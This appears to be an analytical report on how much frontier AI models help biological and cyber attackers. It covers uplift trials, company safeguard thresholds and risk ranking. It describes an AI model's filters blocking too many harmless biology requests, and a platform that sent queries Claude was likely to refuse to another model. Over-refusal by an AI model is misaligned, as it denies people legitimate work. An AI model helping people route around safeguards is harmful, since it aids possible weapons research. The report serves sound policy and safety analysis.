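Other researchers have asked people to write a plan for a biological attack, which experts then grade. The first well-known studies of this kind found little evidence that AI helped. RAND, an American research organization, published a study in 2024 comparing 15 teams, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI had made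 no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement in accuracy, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Gupta and colleagues list the improvement as 2.53-fold.

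Anthropic thought its result differed from RAND's because AI had progressed, since RAND had used models from the summer of 2023. That is plausible, but in a group of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can noticeably raise the average. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible, according to a statement quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The company did not claim that the model had crossed a danger threshold.

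Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, then ran a much larger study and found no material uplift in biology. Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on biological plans and the rest on chemical, radiological or nuclear plans. One group planned with ordinary internet search, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. The graders did not know who had used AI. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, and only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift.

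The standard was demanding, however, so a model could help a fair amount and still not meet it. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. The participants had taken at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, so they weren't complete beginners. The Amazon and Anthropic results don't directly contradict each other, because the two companies used different models and rules.

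Anthropic ran two more trials for Mythos Preview in 2026, this time with experts. In the first, participants who used the model to write a virology plan averaged 4.3 critical failures. Those who used the earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and nobody produced a complete plan. But users of Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6, fewer than users of Opus 4.6. This is probably because the groups differed by chance or in skill, not because the newer model made people perform worse. Such differences could also explain part of the improvement with Mythos Preview. In the second trial, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

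Anthropic later went further about Mythos 5, judging that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still thought the model fell short of enabling new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the next version, notes that Anthropic based its conclusion about that version mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from it. The model had failed to give them sound strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance.

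The most recent planning trial shows how easily a small study can lead to an overconfident conclusion. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported on 20 people with no scientific education who had five hours to write a plan. Ten used its new Beam model and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person, who scored 56, earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

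Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical significance, but still concluded that neither model offered material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because no participants worked without AI. If people with only the internet would all have scored zero, the three scores above zero might even indicate uplift. The result suggests only that most beginners could not get a usable plan from either model in five hours.

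### Trials in a real laboratory

In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for AI to help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research center, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Specialists also helped people who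 got stuck, which makes the small difference even harder to interpret.

The trial whose results were still pending when Bengio's 2026 report was written is far larger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, paid for it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on February 18, 2026, the same month as Bengio's report. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters.

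For eight weeks the participants worked four hours a day on five tasks, three of which together resemble the main steps in producing a virus. The laboratory was at biosafety level 2, which is meant for moderately hazardous material. Participants first took safety training for that level, and the only other instruction they received was in the general use of AI. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

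Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers put the probability that AI helped at about 86%. AI users also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These analyses came after the main result,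 or explored it in more detail, so they are weaker evidence than a positive main result would have been.

| Study | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024, planning | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024, planning | 100 | Internet only | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025, planning | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | About 2.5 times the score |
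| Gupta and colleagues, 2026, planning | 139 in biology | Internet search | No material uplift |
| Reflection AI, 2026, planning | 20 | Another AI model | Median score of zero in both groups |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, questions and computer tasks | 57 | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2024, laboratory | 8 | Internet only | No sign of uplift; everyone did well |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025, laboratory | 10 | Internet only | 4 of 5 succeeded with AI, 3 of 5 without |
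| Hong and colleagues, 2026, laboratory | 153 | Internet only | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why good answers did not lead to good laboratory work

Biologists often attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find difficult to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in the Hong trial seem to have learned some of it from videos, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

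Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on it, yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. The harder tasks involved long sequences of decisions, and the models sometimes gave bad advice on them. In one task they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to get the order right.

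An expert might have caught these errors. Experts also write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, or that anything has gone wrong. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a model that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. That mistake is easy to notice, but a wrong chemical would be much harder for a beginner to spot.

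Some of the gap may close as people get better at using AI. Four in ten of the AI users in the Hong trial never uploaded a picture to a model, even though much of the work required judging things by eye. However, those who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not help much. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

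### What a null result from a small trial is worth

The numbers in the Hong trial are too small to support the conclusion that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without AI and that AI doubles this to 12%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, about 5 people would succeed without AI and about 9 with it, but chance could easily shift each count by two or three. The AI group would need about seven more successes than the other group for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, but the expected difference is only between four and five. The trial would therefore detect the doubling only about 25% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would need about 350 people per group.

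Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles success and a 50% chance that it has no effect. In 1,000 such trials, AI would then double success in 500 and have no effect in the other 500. Of the first 500, 375 would miss the effect. Of the other 500, 475 would show no significant effect, since the usual standard allows false positives in 5% of trials. AI doubles success in 375 of these 850 trials without a significant result, or 44%, so a null result should lower the person's belief that AI doubles success only from 50% to about 44%. With 350 people per group, the same result would lower it to about 17%.

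The real trial was somewhat more informative than this, because the AI group did slightly worse. If the success rate without AI is treated as unknown, the actual counts would lower a 50% belief in doubling to between a quarter and a third, which still leaves doubling as a serious possibility. A smaller effect is even harder to rule out. If AI raised success from 6% to 8.4%, a trial would need about 1,800 people per group to detect the difference reliably.

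Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, and 153 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. All of them underestimated how hard the work was. At the success rate they observed, Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their figure is higher than the one in the example probably because they tested only for an improvement, which is a less strict standard.

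Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should mostly stop aiming for statistical significance. They prefer detailed records of where people get stuck and how the AI helps. Such records would be useful for designing safeguards, but a government couldn't use them to estimate how much more likely an attack has become.

### Other obstacles

Choosing a task is difficult even with enough participants. Researchers can't use the real task, so they need a substitute that stays safe when a beginner does it wrong. It must also be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, so that there is room for AI to improve the results. The tasks in the Anthropic and Los Alamos pilots were probably too easy, while the later tasks in the Hong trial were so hard that hardly anybody finished them.

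Proxy tasks also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so they didn't test whether AI helps someone set up a laboratory or buy supplies without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. Planning studies cover such steps, but only on paper, and the experts who grade the plans have to guess whether they would work.

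Secrecy makes the guesses hard to check. The experts who designed the scoring for Reflection AI deliberately left out several important steps so that the scoring guide would not be dangerous. This was sensible, but a plan could score well and still lack something essential. Hong and colleagues needed approval from an advisory board that included national security specialists before they could publish. Each funder had a seat on the board but no authority over the trial's design.

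The models tested are usually out of date by the time the results appear. The Hong trial ended on August 22, 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, so participants used mostly older models. By December 2026, even the newest model in the trial was more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The participants' models also had no safety filters, unlike the versions available to ordinary customers. The trial may therefore understate what current models could do for a determined person and overstate what the public versions of 2025 would have done.

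### The biological cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report adds some evidence from real use. The company described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

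In the first case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have altered a virus in ways that could help with vaccines but also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent the question to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

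A researcher in another such country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on stronger models limited this person to two weaker ones, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, the much stronger Opus 5 wrote an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

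The last two cases involved toxins, and the researchers described mostly medical aims. Anthropic's filters let nearly all of this work through, as intended, because they exist mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. That is suspicious, but scientists also have innocent reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from an unsupported country, not for weapons work.

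Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended. They were working scientists, and the company said it was not claiming that they meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. They looked suspicious largely because the users hid their location, which people in countries without legal access to Claude have to do to use it for any purpose.

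More importantly, Anthropic wrote in the report that its models from 2025, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly too weak to give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research, but that for its current models "we cannot make that same assurance". Anthropic's own tests can no longer rule out such help, though this doesn't mean the newer models have given it. In 2025, the concern about Opus 4 was a different one. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with only basic scientific training.

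The trials by Hong and by Romero-Severson and their colleagues can't settle this newer concern, because they tested novices. A trained virologist already knows how to handle cells and would notice many of a model's mistakes, so AI might help a virologist much more than it helped the novices, or it might help less, since an expert has less to learn. Anthropic's expert trials cover only the planning. A laboratory trial with experts would face the same legal limits, and experts are harder to recruit.

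## How company thresholds turned evidence into safeguards

AI companies had to decide how to handle cyber and biological risks before any study could settle how much their models helped attackers. They make these decisions under their frontier safety frameworks, usually using capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

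### From a named danger to a safeguard

Under a typical framework, a company names a danger, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and applies safeguards if it has. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, is a well-documented example.

OpenAI has two thresholds for the danger of large-scale hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

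No single test can show this, so OpenAI looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently. It then chose a test for each skill: professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, a simulated network, and CVE-Bench.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), high scores on all three tests are necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the puzzles follow scripted paths and the simulated network has no defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. Treating a model as past a threshold because tests could not rule it out is called precautionary classification.

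The safeguards included automated monitoring, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and a vetting program for users who wanted access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defense, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has followed similar steps. Under the second version, from October 2024, the company could release a model if it was far enough below every threshold, or if it had passed one but the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below, but only for dangers that had a threshold, and hacking had none.

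### How the companies define their thresholds

| Company | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold in its main policy |
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
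| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's lower biology threshold and OpenAI's High biology threshold depend on how much a model helps people, while OpenAI's hacking thresholds mostly depend on what a model can do by itself, so they require different evidence. A company can show that a model automates an attack by letting it attack a practice network. Showing that a model helps novices make biological weapons requires an uplift study, and those studies have been small, inconclusive or limited to proxy tasks. The strongest finding a company can honestly report about biology may therefore be that it can't rule out such help.

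OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) have both had a threshold for hacking since the first versions of their frameworks. In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic wrote only that cyber operations "require significant investigation", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online commentary. Anthropic added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI and one on automated research, but none on hacking.

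This appears to conflict with Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), according to which every member firm has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member. It published a second framework in December 2025 to comply with a California law, and that framework has tiers for cyber offense, which probably explains the discrepancy.

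For legal purposes, Anthropic defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is about the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. This difference may be why hacking appears only in the legal framework. A cyberattack could fairly easily cost a billion dollars, but it is much harder to see how one would threaten humanity.

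### The decisions in order

| Date | Model | Danger | Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology | Stronger safeguards | Could not rule out the danger |
| By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Hacking | Early-warning alert, but below the threshold | Test scores |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Biology | Treated as High | Precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Biology | Treated as High | Precaution |
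| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Biology | Extra safeguards | Early-warning alert and precaution |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | Hacking | Below High | Fell short on at least one test |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Hacking | Treated as High | Could not rule out High |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | Hacking | First general-purpose model with High safeguards | Same approach as for GPT-5.3-Codex |
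| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Hacking | Selected organizations only | Demonstrated ability |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Both | General release with new hacking filters and much broader biology filters | Demonstrated hacking ability; growing doubt about biology |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Both | High in both, below Critical in hacking | Could not attack hardened targets on its own |
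| August 2026 | Astra, before release (OpenAI) | Hacking | Some internal work paused | Could not rule out Critical |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Biology | About 85% fewer blocks | Too many harmless requests blocked |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Hacking | Critical; advanced functions restricted | Demonstrated ability |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Biology | Same safeguards as Fable 5 | Past the lower threshold, short of the higher one |
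| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Both | Filters kept; vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Filters make general release possible |

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them early because it expected that a coming model might need them, although its previous best model did not. The trial in which people with Opus 4 wrote better weapons plans added to the concern that the model needed these protections, but did not settle whether it did.

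OpenAI announced its own preparations in June 2025. The next month it classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. That month Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early-warning alert. Google sets these alerts below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare.

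The order was different at Google, where Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking by June, before Deep Think set off the one for biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert seems to have been the first for cyber at any of the three companies. Google judged that the model was still below the threshold, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Biology was therefore the first area to lead to added safeguards in 2025, but not the first to set off an alert.

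### OpenAI's first High rating for hacking

OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for proof that the model could carry out serious attacks. It gave the same reasoning it had given for biology, in almost the same words.

OpenAI waited for a model to pass every hacking test before treating it as High in that area. Since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it had expected its models to reach High in hacking soon, but it kept that model and GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold because each fell short on at least one test. In biology, OpenAI treated a model as High despite mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median virologist at solving virology problems but did worse than the median expert (42%) at correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

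The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already rated the whole GPT-5 series High in biology and would have needed new evidence to lower the rating. OpenAI also deliberately leans toward caution by counting a refusal to answer as a success when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Still, a High rating seems to have required somewhat more evidence in hacking than in biology.

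The difference between a model rated High and one that was not could also be small. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency needed for High. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag puzzles, though the difference may have been clearer on the simulated network.

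### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. After testing how well the model found and exploited software flaws, Anthropic reasoned that these skills would help attackers if everyone had them. It therefore limited access to a small number of partners, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software first.

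Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the most restrictive release in the table. The policy had no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" it. To some extent, this seems to show both that Anthropic acts responsibly even when its rules don't force it to and that the rules did not cover the danger that mattered most that spring.

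Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available, so it did not exactly cancel a public launch. The company first gave the model to an even smaller group, then chose the limited launch after feedback that one of its staff called "overwhelmingly clear."

In the same system card, Anthropic handled biology differently from hacking, for which it cited demonstrated ability. The company found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had passed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but applied strong filters anyway.

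The biology filters, however, blocked dangerous requests, while the hacking filters only monitored for them, because the partners needed the model to look for flaws and write exploits. Anthropic instead controlled the hacking risk by choosing who got the model. This excluded most of its potential customers, whereas the biology safeguards of 2025 had not kept any of the models in the table from the public. It is reasonable to want more evidence before withholding a model from most customers than before releasing it with filters.

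Anthropic made the same abilities more widely available once it trusted its filters. It released Fable 5 on June 9 with filters that hand hacking requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. In the company's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to get around them. Outsiders in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the filters, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking filters lifted.

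### From doubt to proof in under a month

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much more demanding than its High threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below Critical because the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets on its own.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and moved testing to isolated environments. OpenAI compared this with its June 2025 preparations on biology and wrote that it was "applying the same principle here".

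On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The main evidence was the model's success against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions.

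Companies therefore adopted some cyber safeguards because of doubt, as they had with biological safeguards, and others because of proof of danger. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview followed such proof, while OpenAI acted on doubt in February and again in August. Google's 2025 alert also came before any demonstrated danger, though it led to preparations rather than restrictions on the model.

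The more consistent difference is that doubt lasts longer in biology than in hacking. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding on Astra in 25 days, because its experts could test the model on real software and see whether the exploits worked. In April 2026, almost a year after adding safeguards to Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether its best model had passed the lower biology threshold. By late 2026 the hacking decisions therefore rested on firmer evidence than the biology decisions, even where the companies had started from the same principle.

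### What happened to the biological safeguards

The companies did not relax their biology safeguards to focus on hacking. OpenAI still treated its models as High in biology in July 2026. Anthropic tightened its biology filters considerably, then loosened them.

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company said it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company admitted that the filters were too broad and explained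 that it had wanted to release the model quickly.

In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the aim was to stop blocking harmless requests and that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology was still off limits. The new safeguards were much looser than those in June but probably still stricter than those in 2025. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong filters for both biology and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in biomedical research as well as cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos.

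Anthropic's safeguards also had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when its biology filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic, and a missing filter doesn't mean that anyone misused the models. But the gap lasted eleven months, starting when Anthropic first deployed the filters. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026.

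### Companies judging themselves

A common criticism of these frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether it has passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on each risk report. At OpenAI, leaders review test results with an internal advisory group. These people have a strong commercial interest in releasing the models.

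A change to Anthropic's higher biology threshold shows why critics worry. In April 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. On May 26, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Two weeks later, it released Fable 5. It judged that the underlying model fell short of the new threshold, though it thought the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. That level of uplift would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold under the old wording.

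Anthropic has good arguments in its defense. In April it had written that the old wording, read literally, already covered many models, and that it would probably revise that wording. The new version is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 and not only far worse ones. The change may also have made little practical difference. For a model past the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses, and it did roughly that when it broadened the filters on Fable 5. Still, the threshold does not bind Anthropic very tightly if the company can redefine it two weeks before a release.

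The February 2026 rewrite loosened the policy more generally. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but any company could use it to justify almost any release.

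Anthropic largely accepts the criticism of self-assessment, writing in a June 2026 proposal for new laws, "Self-assessment is not enough" (Anthropic, 2026). It proposed requiring large developers to give independent evaluators access to their best models and unredacted risk reports, and having the evaluators publish their conclusions. It also suggested ways for a government agency to fine developers or block releases. The proposal covers four dangers: offensive hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. OpenAI responded with a more limited promise to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra.

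Until such laws exist, outside review is mostly voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits important information, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one. The policy requires the reports to cover only the dangers listed in its table. The August 2026 report analyzed misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not hacking, the danger that led to Anthropic's most restrictive release. The UK AI Security Institute tests the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models but does not rule on whether the company should release them.

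## How evidence should change a risk ranking

A company can apply its thresholds without deciding whether hacking or biology is the worse danger, because each threshold covers only one of them. People who rank the two usually compare their expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. The formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) has three factors (threat, vulnerability and consequence), but the first two together roughly correspond to probability.

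### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 30% chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic that does $10 trillion.

| Scenario | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% of $10 billion = $3 billion | 0.1% of $10 trillion = $10 billion | Biology |
| Cyber probability doubles | 60% of $10 billion = $6 billion | $10 billion | Biology |
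| Biological probability falls tenfold | $3 billion | 0.01% of $10 trillion = $1 billion | Hacking |
| Cyber damage quadruples | 30% of $40 billion = $12 billion | $10 billion | Hacking |

A higher probability of the cyberattack could not by itself put hacking ahead of biology. Even if the attack were certain to happen every year, it would cost $10 billion a year, which only ties with biology. To move ahead, hacking would have to become more damaging or happen more than once a year. Biology would also lose its lead if the annual probability of the pandemic were below 0.03%, and nobody can tell from experience whether such a pandemic happens once in 1,000 years or once in 3,300. A report writer could therefore be right to keep biology first even while correctly saying that attackers use AI far more than they used to.

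Ranking risks by the harm AI adds can give a different order from ranking them by total harm. Suppose that without AI the cyberattack would have a 10% chance and the pandemic a 0.09% chance. AI then adds $2 billion of expected harm through hacking and $1 billion through biology, so hacking ranks first by added harm even though biology still has the larger total.

### What a quiet period shows

The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack is very weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the biological danger much, because such attacks are rare events.

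Suppose that biological attacks would happen at random once in 30 years on average without AI, and that AI may have doubled that rate. The chance of no attack in a given period is *e*^(−*n*), where *n* is the expected number of attacks. Over three years, *n* is 0.1 without the doubling and 0.2 with it, so the chance of no attack is 90% or 82%, respectively. Someone who started out 50% sure of the doubling should still be about 47% sure after three years without an attack. It would take about 88 such years to bring that down to 5%.

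An attack would also be weaker evidence than most people expect. If at least one happened within the three years, the same person should move from 50% to about 66%. In practice, governments react much more strongly. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people and greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet, according to Peter Bergen's 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point.

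Serious cyberattacks, unlike biological ones, are common enough for a change in their rate to show up quickly. In a country with 200 serious attacks a year, chance would typically move the count by about 14 in either direction, so a doubling would be obvious within a year. It would be harder to work out how much of the rise AI caused. Anyone who revises a risk ranking only after incidents will therefore update the estimate for hacking often and the estimate for biology rarely, even if both dangers are growing at the same rate.

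### The case for giving hacking more weight

Hacking already does a lot of measurable damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported U.S. losses for 2024, which is a lower bound. An estimate built on such figures may be badly wrong, but new data can correct it.

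The worked example also understates the harm from hacking because it treats hacking as one large event, when most of the real damage comes from a huge number of small ones. If that damage totals $500 billion a year, a 2% increase caused by AI would add $10 billion, as much as the expected harm of the imaginary pandemic.

Hacking may also be more severe than its direct damage suggests. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than pathogens, but they can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field. An attack on a hospital network during an epidemic would be one example.

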